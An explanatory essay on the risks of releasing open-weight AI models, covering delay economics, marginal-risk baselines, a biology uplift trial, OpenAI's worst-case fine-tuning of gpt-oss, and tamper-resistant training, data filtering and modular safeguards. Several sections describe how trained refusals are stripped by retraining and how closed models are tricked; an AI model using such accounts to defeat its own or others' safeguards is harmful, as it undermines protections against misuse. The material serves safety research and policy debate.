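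The signatories were more cautious than he implied, but they did not address biological weapons, and his example shows why that omission matters. Even with a model's help, making and injecting billions of vaccine doses would take far longer than the afternoon a programmer may need to fix a software flaw.

He also did not say what should happen to a model that failed the tests he wanted, which were meant to show whether open weights add risk and whether anyone can reduce it. A closed developer could add filters, monitor its customers and try again. Because a developer that wanted to publish the weights could not rely on those measures, the same tests might in practice keep many open-weight models from release, even without a ban on all of them.

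### What a year's delay is worth

Whether a developer should wait depends on how much is lost by waiting. Suppose releasing a model would bring one unit of benefit a year for ten years, with a 5 per cent chance of also causing harm *H*, measured in the same units. A year of testing would reveal whether the release would cause that harm.

If the developer publishes now, the expected value is 10 − 0.05*H*. If it waits, there is a 95 per cent chance that the tests will show the model to be safe, and the public will then get nine years of benefit. Otherwise the developer keeps the weights private and the public gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. It is the better choice when

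8.55 > 10 − 0.05*H*, or *H* > 29.

Delaying release is worthwhile only if the possible harm is at least about three times as large as the model's total benefit to people over ten years. If the worst outcome is more spam, the developer should publish at once, but if it is a pandemic, a year's delay is a small loss by comparison. The delay is valuable only because release is irreversible. A developer that could withdraw the model would release it immediately, learn from what happened, and limit the harm to what occurred before the withdrawal. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

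With a chance of harm *p* instead of 5 per cent, waiting wins when *H* exceeds 1/*p* + 9. Two people can therefore accept the whole calculation and still disagree about release because one of them thinks the danger is much less likely. Other changes to the example also move the threshold:

| Change to the example | Waiting wins when *H* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| The chance of harm is 1 per cent | 109 |
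| Testing catches only half of the dangerous models | 49 |
| The developer offers the model through its own servers during the year, safely, and people get half the usual benefit | 19 |
| There is a 50 per cent chance that somebody else publishes an equal model at the end of the year, whatever the tests show | 49 |
| That chance is 90 per cent | 209 |
| That chance is 100 per cent | Waiting never wins |

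Seger and colleagues recommended staged release, which is similar to the hosted year. A developer first offers versions of a model through its servers and watches how people use them. If it has to add many safeguards along the way, that is a strong sign that people would misuse the published weights, because they could remove those safeguards. The trial reveals less about what people could do by retraining the model, so Seger and colleagues wanted testers to be able to fine-tune it before release. Under the loss-of-control version of the argument, even a perfect test of the original model would not be enough, since the danger may come from a modified version that somebody makes years later.

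### If somebody else releases an equal model

The table's last row gives the main reply to the argument. If another developer is certain to publish an equally capable model, the harm will come anyway, and waiting only delays the public's benefit by a year. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that Chinese laboratories have already disproved the assumption that withholding a model in the United States slows the technology everywhere. Seger and colleagues allowed for this in 2023 by listing "counterfactual possession", the likelihood that an attacker would get the same knowledge without publication, among the factors that decide whether publishing does harm.

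Withholding the best models gave defenders some extra months, though fewer than before. Anthropic had restricted its hacking model, Claude Mythos, to vetted partners when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for free. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Mythos at finding particular kinds of security flaws, but CAISI's broader tests showed it well behind the strongest closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with the gap of six to ten months it had measured earlier.

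The reply is therefore strongest for a developer whose model is no better than those already public, and weakest for the first to publish a new capability. Z.ai was arguably in the weaker position in August. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In late September Anthropic published a report arguing that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its report may exaggerate the danger. But if the report was right, nobody could respond by recalling the model.

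Each developer can also cite the others as a reason not to wait, and each may be right. Seger and colleagues wrote that a company that released in stages could lose customers to less patient rivals unless regulators required the same of everyone. If every developer waited, the threshold in the example would fall back to 29. Amodei therefore wrote that testing would have to be global and include China. He thought Beijing might cooperate to prevent biological weapons made with AI, because a pandemic would threaten China too. He gave no such reason for cyberattacks, and governments that hack one another have less incentive to agree about them.

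## How much risk a release adds to what already exists

Anyone deciding whether to delay a release needs an estimate of its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a method for estimating it. The paper defines the term for deliberate misuse only, and compares open-weight models with closed models or older technologies such as web search. More than half of the 25 authors were academics, and others worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

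### Six steps and seven studies

The method comes from computer security, where specialists work out who might attack a system, and how, before they choose defences. An analyst who uses it has to:

1. name the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and by what means;
2. describe how much of this harm people already do without open models;
3. describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and laws;
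4. produce evidence that open models add to the harm in spite of those defences;
5. work out how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

For phishing, the second and third steps matter most. Criminals already send enormous numbers of fake emails. According to AI Snake Oil's summary of *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, email providers check the sender's network traffic as well as the message, and operating systems warn users about malware. A language model can improve the wording, but that doesn't help a scammer whose traffic looks suspicious. Anyone who claims that open models make phishing worse has to show that better wording gets more scams through.

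Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. The exception concerned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

One of the six was a 2023 paper by Anjali Gopal and colleagues on whether published weights would give people access to pandemic viruses. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the paper's main recommendation was essentially to ban open models. Kapoor and colleagues thought it clearly identified the threat as an untrained person obtaining a dangerous pathogen. But Gopal and colleagues did not describe how much such a person could do without AI, or compare the model's answers with what was on the internet. They assumed that closed models' safeguards worked, and did not consider that people get round them. They mentioned some obstacles to an attack, but not controls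 on raw materials or on machines that print DNA. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, and at OpenAI later compared language models with the internet, and neither group found that the models gave people significantly more access to the necessary information.

Seger and colleagues made a careful case for withholding some models, but Kapoor and colleagues found that its section on hacking described the creation of malware only broadly, without saying who the attackers were or how common such attacks already were. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation had evidence that language models made propaganda cheaper to write. It did not cover whether anyone would believe the propaganda, or the cost of running the fake accounts that spread it, which is probably higher than the cost of writing it.

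The method can also count against a release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. Open image generators still added considerable risk, because users could tune them to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and there were already documented victims. Since nobody could withdraw the generators, Kapoor and colleagues recommended targeting specially tuned versions and the people who distribute the images. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time.

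They also said that an incomplete study could still be correct, but had not shown that open models added risk. Whether this lack of evidence justifies releasing a model depends on who has the burden of proof. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly and waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. They are right that missing evidence can't show a release to be safe, but developers could release hardly anything if they had to rule out every imaginable harm.

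Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method can't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They left out scenarios in which AI takes over, so safety advocates who mainly fear loss of control will find little in their work. Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI also left this danger out of their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, but their reason was that they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than closed release does.

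### Compared with what?

Two people can use the same method to estimate the risk a release adds and get very different results because they start from different baselines. Suppose a determined amateur has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out some attack with only a search engine, 3 per cent with a closed model that refuses many of his requests, and 3.8 per cent with the best open-weight model already in circulation. A developer then publishes a slightly better model that raises the chance to 4 per cent.

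| Baseline | Chance of success before | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 2 points, or twice the chance |
| Closed model with safeguards | 3% | 1 point, or a third more |
| Open-weight models already out | 3.8% | 0.2 points, or about 5% more |

These invented figures are consistent with each other, but they measure different things. The first row gives the effect of AI as a whole since the web-search era. The second gives the effect of publishing a model rather than offering it through an app. Only the third isolates the effect of this particular release, and a developer with a model ready to publish will naturally prefer that row.

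In 2024 Zuckerberg chose web search as his baseline. This helped the case for open release when models offered little that a patient person couldn't look up. As models improve, web search becomes the hardest of the three baselines for defenders to meet, and they have more reason to compare releases with rival models instead.

The risk that closed models already pose depends on how well their safeguards work. If anyone can bypass them, publishing an open model of the same ability adds very little risk. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is safer, and wanted analysts to examine the safeguards first. But closed developers can improve their safeguards, so the gap in risk between closed and open models may grow from one year to the next.

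*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a reasonable argument for measuring added risk. It says that where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, a limit on the increase is usually better than a limit on the total, which would make a developer responsible for hacking that predates it. But the increase should be an absolute number, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. The baseline is harder to choose. If each company's baseline includes the models it expects from its competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

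Some closed developers already make a similar allowance. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes company policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI considers it generally sensible to pay attention to marginal risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows the company to justify deployment by the increase in risk relative to competitors, and the review lowered the framework's score for this. Open-weight models are particularly important here because they stay in everybody's baseline permanently, whereas a company can stop offering a weakly protected closed model.

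### Ten small increases

Critics of marginal risk often use the phrase "boiling frog", after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it dies. Suppose that criminals carry out 100 successful attacks each year. Ten developers then each publish a model, one after another, and each release raises the number of attacks by 10 per cent from its previous level.

| After release | Successful attacks a year | Added by this release | Increase since the start |
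|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | | |
| 1st | 110 | 10 | 10% |
| 5th | 161 | 15 | 61% |
| 10th | 259 | 24 | 159% |

If ten developers release models one after another and each model raises the number of attacks by 10 per cent, each developer can truthfully say that its own model added only 10 per cent. Together, the releases raise the number of attacks to about 2.6 times the starting figure (1.1^10 ≈ 2.59). Later releases add more attacks than early ones because each 10 per cent applies to a larger number.

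*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially, and calls the practice a "slippery slope" for open-weight releases in particular. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least say whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available, because their safety policies are inconsistent about it. Z.ai and Concordia AI accepted that small increases can compound across releases that each look acceptable, but still recommended the lightest checks for models well below the best closed ones. Since the best closed models keep improving, a model that would have needed the strictest tests one year might need only light ones two years later, without being any safer.

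The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests solving this by fixing a tolerable level of risk first and measuring each release against it. If governments in the example set a limit of 150 attacks a year, the first four releases would bring the number to 146, and the fifth would exceed the limit.

The fifth developer could fairly object to a limit on total risk, because its model adds hardly more attacks than the fourth did. Such a limit works only if it binds everyone who could break it, whereas a developer can calculate marginal risk on its own. This helps explain why companies like using marginal risk.

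The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal risk as an excuse on moral grounds. It grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable defence, but not for people who endanger everyone's lives, and argues that developers who reason this way make it harder to agree that nobody should build the dangerous technology. The objection is persuasive against an industry that could reach such an agreement, but less so against a single developer who has tried and failed to get one.

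The ratchet is also only a calculation until someone shows that releases add attacks, and how many. The table assumes that defenders do not improve between releases. If they stopped a tenth of the remaining attacks after each release, annual attacks would fall slightly, to about 90 after the tenth release. Whether they can keep up is a separate question, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology.

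### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Until recently, most evidence about whether AI helps people make biological weapons came from written exercises rather than laboratory work. The RAND and OpenAI studies, for instance, covered planning and finding information. A person who knows how to make a virus in theory may still fail in the laboratory, where much depends on manual skill and unwritten knowledge.

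In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in four-hour sessions on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

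The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The researchers' preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so.

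The trial could have missed a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and experts they surveyed had forecast 12 and 27 per cent. The work proved much harder, and with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The AI group more often did better on the smaller outcomes. In that group 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that participants with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval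 from 0.74 to 2.62. The results therefore fit anything from AI making a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed to making success more than two and a half times as likely.

The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It would also be wrong to multiply 1.4 by itself for each further task, because the same model gave a ratio of about 1.3 for completing all three core tasks, again with a wide interval.

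The chat records help explain why the benefit was modest. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, however, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

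The trial measures marginal risk against the web-search baseline. It compares closed models plus the internet with the internet alone, so it can't show how much risk publishing weights adds beyond that of a closed service. But because the classifiers were off, it gives a rough idea of how much an equally capable open-weight model would help a beginner after someone removed its safeguards.

Some conditions made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and buy materials without attracting attention. Others made it harder, since participants could not study in the evenings or ask for help, and a real attacker might have more than eight weeks. Practised users might also get more out of the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, noting that newer specialist models make fewer errors with genetic sequences,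 a weakness of the models they tested. Newer models have surpassed the best of mid-2025, and open-weight developers have kept publishing stronger ones.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board and commented on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, while the novices were still working, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion, its first open-weight language models since 2019. It had delayed them in July for further safety tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests on biology and hacking.

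Because anyone could remove the model's refusals, OpenAI researchers made the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could, assuming that a skilled, well-funded attacker would try the same. They wanted to know whether gpt-oss could do more than existing models, and how much more a determined person could get out of it after release.

They compared this version with models that people could already get. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The closed model was OpenAI's o3 without its trained refusals, which approximated what an attacker might get by tricking it. Wallace and colleagues used two of the three baselines. They gave more weight to the harm a model adds to existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because nobody can intervene once the weights are published.

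In biology, the worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most biology tests another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss. The worst-case version also fell short of o3 in hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was available, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

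They pointed out that they had tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible but had tested the Chinese models only as released. Their comparison therefore understated how dangerous the existing models could be in an attacker's hands, and gpt-oss probably added less risk than it appeared to.

The choice of o3 as the comparison also matters. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. A few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, however, it had started treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Compared with o3, gpt-oss looks like it falls below the threshold, but it also looks not far behind the first product OpenAI had treated as High.

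*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds the same test results more worrying. It stresses that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. However, Wallace and colleagues found that the models fell far short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

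In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise the way OpenAI used the result more than the result itself. They call the comparison with existing models a "moving target" and say OpenAI applied it under its own rules, without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI did at least publish its reasoning, so outsiders could find the flaws in it.

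### What each side can take from these numbers

The novices in the trial could use o3, among other models. If gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o3, the trial gives some indication of how much gpt-oss could have helped a beginner who had removed its safeguards. A defender of open release can reasonably conclude that it would have helped a little with some tasks, and that most beginners would still have failed. Gpt-oss added little to what the Chinese models already released could do, and access to models that scored high on written tests did not make the novices competent virologists.

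A safety advocate can accept all of this and draw a different conclusion. The trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled a beginner's chances. The AI group got further at almost every step, as one might expect to see before larger gains in finished work. The studies cover novices and the models of one summer, and people with some training may get more help from a model because they can recognize its mistakes. If each later release is a little better than the last, the same comparison with existing models that supported releasing gpt-oss might support releasing all of them.

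Better experiments could bring the two sides closer. People who defend releases because they think the added risk is small should change their minds if novices with a new open-weight model clearly outperformed novices with older ones and the internet. Safety advocates should worry less about beginners if, in a trial large enough to detect a difference, practised users of the newest models did no better than people with the internet alone. The 2025 trial was too small for this. Detecting a doubling of success rates like those it found, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, would take about 320 people in each group by the usual statistical standards, roughly four times as many as took part.

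Even a precise ratio would not fully settle the disagreement, because the added risk also depends on how likely an attack is without AI. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody releases a pathogen that kills ten million people, and AI makes this 1.4 times as likely. That would add an average of 4,000 deaths a year, which few people would call marginal. If the chance is 1 in a million, the same ratio adds four deaths a year. Nobody can measure that starting chance in a laboratory. It depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic and how far they would get without AI, and past attacks are a poor guide to the rare one that might succeed.

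## Whether safeguards can survive release

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it, its researchers assumed that somebody would remove the model's refusals. If developers could build safeguards that withstood removal, the worst case would be milder and a release would add less risk. Researchers have made some progress, mostly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, which has proved much more durable than teaching it to refuse.

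### What a download leaves behind

A company that runs a closed model can check all of the model's inputs and outputs. It may use one program to screen users' requests and another to screen the answers, while employees look for suspicious accounts and close them. According to CBS News, such checks helped Anthropic discover in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

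All of these measures depend on the company's servers, so they don't apply to downloaded copies of the model. A developer can publish a screening program alongside a model, but users can choose not to run it. Cappos, the professor who compared models to helpers, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is too strong for most users. A school that runs its own chatbot, for example, has good reason to leave the filter on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and Concordia AI, says that optional filters prevent accidents and deter people with little skill.

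After release, a developer's only safeguards against someone who intends harm are those it trained into the weights. Studies from the time of Llama 2 to that of GLM-5.3 in 2026 have found that people can remove trained refusals cheaply and with little loss of the model's ability. The framework cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

### Training a model to resist retraining

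In 2024 several researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and their collaborators tried to make safeguards that would survive. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, started with a model whose dangerous knowledge they had already suppressed by an ordinary method. They then had the training program play the attacker. In each round it retrained a copy of the model to bring the knowledge back, measured how well that had worked, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attempt would work less well next time. In symbols, the program looked for weights *θ* that made

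*a* · E[*D*(attack(*θ*))] + *b* · *R*(*θ*)

as small as possible. *D* is small when the retrained copy's answers on dangerous subjects are close to guesswork, and E takes the average over many simulated attacks. *R* grows when the model gets worse at everything else. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the method to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker or hacker would need to know, and random guessing would get about 25 per cent of them right. The researchers then attacked the model in up to 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights.

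| Subject | Correct with no safeguard | After attack, best other method | After attack, new method | Correct on unrelated subjects, without and with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The other methods lost most of their effect under attack, while the new one kept the model's scores near random guessing in chemistry and computer security and well below its original score in biology. But it also lowered scores on subjects unrelated to weapons by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few developers would publish a model that had become so much worse at history or law, especially if a rival was about to publish one that hadn't.

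The method was much less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, 63.9 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test got through, compared with 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary safety training, and the model's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues did not try to stop people who trick a model with clever prompts, or anyone who could afford a significant fraction of the cost of training it. They acknowledged that the protection varied when attackers used kinds of retraining unlike those used to develop it.

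That last weakness matters most because attackers can choose their method after seeing the defence. Other researchers later found that the safeguard struggled against retraining and could leave the model less fluent. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough data and retraining can undo the safeguards of any model. They think developers can at most make this too burdensome for most people who would do harm.

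### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had been adding safeguards too late. They argued that training a finished model to behave differently rarely changes what it has already learned, so a little more training can bring the old knowledge back. They instead removed dangerous material from the data before training the model. Most of them worked at the British government's AI Security Institute or at the open-model group EleutherAI, so the work came partly from people who want weights to be public.

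Their filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for a list of terms related to biological threats and passed any document containing fewer than two of them. More than nine documents in ten passed this stage. A small language model, which the team had trained on expert-labelled examples, then classified the rest, and those too close to dangerous biology were removed. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list had caught, about one in twelve.

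Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did far worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of scientific text on the filtered subjects, but the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much retraining. Ordinary retraining on harmless text, which quickly undid the other safeguards in the comparison, did not bring the knowledge back either. That would matter to a hospital that adapts a model for its own use and does not want to make it dangerous.

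This is the best result so far, but O'Brien and colleagues did not call it a solution. Ten thousand steps is few in absolute terms, and someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands more. They thought good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The biology texts they used came from a set of data and test questions that had cost more than $200,000 to make. Those texts were fairly harmless, and dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. This difficulty could stop a lone amateur, but probably not a government.

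Filtered models can also use information that somebody gives them, and they answered well when testers supplied a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. This is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may need the document explained. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, helped limit the use of supplied documents, but every defence failed when the testers combined documents with retraining.

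Filtering training text is much better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. When other teams filtered out insults and harmful instructions, their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training text, so removing that share removes the facts, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. It may also need to have seen bad behaviour to recognize it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites two findings that models trained on less of the undesired material can be harder to teach to refuse correctly. Filtering may therefore produce a model that knows less about viruses but is no better at recognizing users who intend harm.

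Filtering has not always worked on knowledge either. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, but they couldn't establish why, because developers rarely publish how much they removed or how. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, the field in which GLM-5.3 has caused the most alarm, because the skills of attackers and defenders overlap closely. Biology has some of the same difficulty, since a model trained without material on dangerous viruses is less useful to somebody who wants to make a vaccine.

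O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about biological threats. This gave no further benefit, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering forces a developer to choose between a model that knows the subject and one that doesn't, or pay to train both. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried to get both from a single training run. Most of them worked at the company AE Studio, and two worked at Anthropic.

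Researchers added a small module to an ordinary model for each sensitive subject. General training text changed the main part of the model. Virology text always changed the virology module but only sometimes changed the main part, so the virology knowledge collected mostly in the module. Switching that module off produced a model much like one that had never been trained on the virology papers.

To measure this, Roland and colleagues asked how much training an ordinary model would need to predict text on a subject as well as the model being tested. The score is a share of the ordinary model's full training, so 0.6 means 60 per cent. In a first experiment on two million synthetic children's stories, the subjects they kept scored 0.95, almost the same as with separate filtered models, and general ability scored 0.94. One of the subjects they removed scored 0.61 rather than zero, because a model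 that has never read about a subject can still use its general grasp of language to guess the next word.

They then used real text on virology, computer security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language uncommon enough to stand in for a company's private code. The modular model again came close to filtering. It did better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject label, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects against 0.85. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, whereas the module seems to absorb much of what they teach. Since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly, this may be the method's most practical advantage.

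Training five versions of the model took about as much computing power as training one, whereas producing five versions by filtering would take five times as much. Switching on one module enlarged the active part of the affected layers by at most 10 per cent. General ability fell only slightly.

The evidence is weaker on resistance to attack. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues had used, and said that a more determined attacker should be able to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model. Both filtering and modules removed more of a subject as models grew, but the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and Meta's Muse Spark Open has more than 160 times as many. The test attack also stayed the same size throughout, so some of the added resistance in larger models may only reflect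 a relatively weaker attack. Nobody has yet checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could remove the dangerous modules and publish the rest. In the July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei cited the research as a promising way to make open weights safer. A company that sells closed models could also use the method to offer the virology module only to approved laboratories.

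Supporters of open weights see this as the drawback, because the public would get the reduced model and the developer would decide who could use the complete one. People who use open-weight models for defensive work would be worse off. After its break-in, for example, Hugging Face would have got much less help from an open-weight model that lacked the computer-security module.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving dangerous knowledge into removable parts after the main training, so that a developer could apply the method to an existing model. Someone can also teach a published model something it never knew. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to make models resist this, and describes the problem as largely unexplored. Z.ai and Concordia AI also mention encrypting a model so that it runs only after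 an authorized party unlocks it. Nobody has shown this to work on the largest models, and a model that required such authorization would hardly be open.

Critics have objected that such techniques either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get round. Özcan and colleagues report these objections but think it "far too early" to dismiss the techniques. The results for biology support their view, since filtering avoided most of the damage that tamper-resistant training had done a year earlier. It is still unclear whether filtering can do the same for hacking.

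### Closed models fail too

Accelerationists and other defenders of open weights reply that closed models don't meet the standard these studies apply to open ones. People trick closed models every day, and paid fine-tuning services can override their refusals too. Andreessen and Howard both argued that companies cannot prevent the theft of their weights. If closed safeguards are nearly as weak, publishing the weights sacrifices little safety.

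Much of this is true, and safety researchers say some of it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues write that the classifiers screening requests to closed models are unlikely to stop every attack. Safety advocates answer that a closed developer who learns of a failure can fix it for every user and perhaps trace who exploited it, whereas an attack that works on open weights will keep working as long as anyone has a copy.

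That answer depends on the company noticing the misuse. A careful criminal who finds a new trick and uses it sparingly may get what he needs before the company notices. Closed safeguards also depend on the company's effort, and a company that doesn't monitor its customers gains little from being able to. Still, each time a company discovers a failure, it can make the next attempt harder.

A company can't patch a stolen copy of its model. The thief gets the weights without the output filters, monitoring or account bans, just like someone who downloads an open model. The only remedy is to prevent the theft, which many safety advocates also want. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would also help, because the stolen weights wouldn't contain that knowledge. Modular training would help less, because a company that offers the dangerous modules to approved customers has to keep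 the complete model on its servers, where a thief could steal it.

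## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

No safeguard yet stops a determined person from misusing a published model, so the danger of a release depends partly on how well everyone else can use the same model to defend themselves. Leahy told Hotz in 2023 that everything depended on this offence-defence balance, a term from the study of war, but neither man had any measurements. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about the balance in hacking but very little about other fields.

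People use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including how tempting attacks are, how difficult they are and how much damage they do. One of these can favor defenders while another favors attackers. If banks used AI to stop most break-ins but the few that succeeded were far more destructive, attacking would be harder, yet the total damage could still grow.

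### When both sides get better tools

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts a 2019 finding by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance. They found that more investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is already high. For example, an army with too few soldiers to cover its border leaves gaps that an invader with a few more soldiers can exploit, but those gaps disappear once the defender has enough soldiers to fill the whole border.

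Something similar can happen with software. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it separately with equally good tools, so that each side has the same chance *p* of finding any one flaw. Defenders repair a share *s* of the flaws they find. The average number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders have not repaired is then

100 × *p* × (1 − *s* × *p*).

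| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws open to attackers if defenders repair all they find | Flaws open to attackers if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, better tools help attackers no matter how many flaws each side finds. Whether giving everyone better tools makes software safer therefore depends heavily on how many repairs reach the computers people use.

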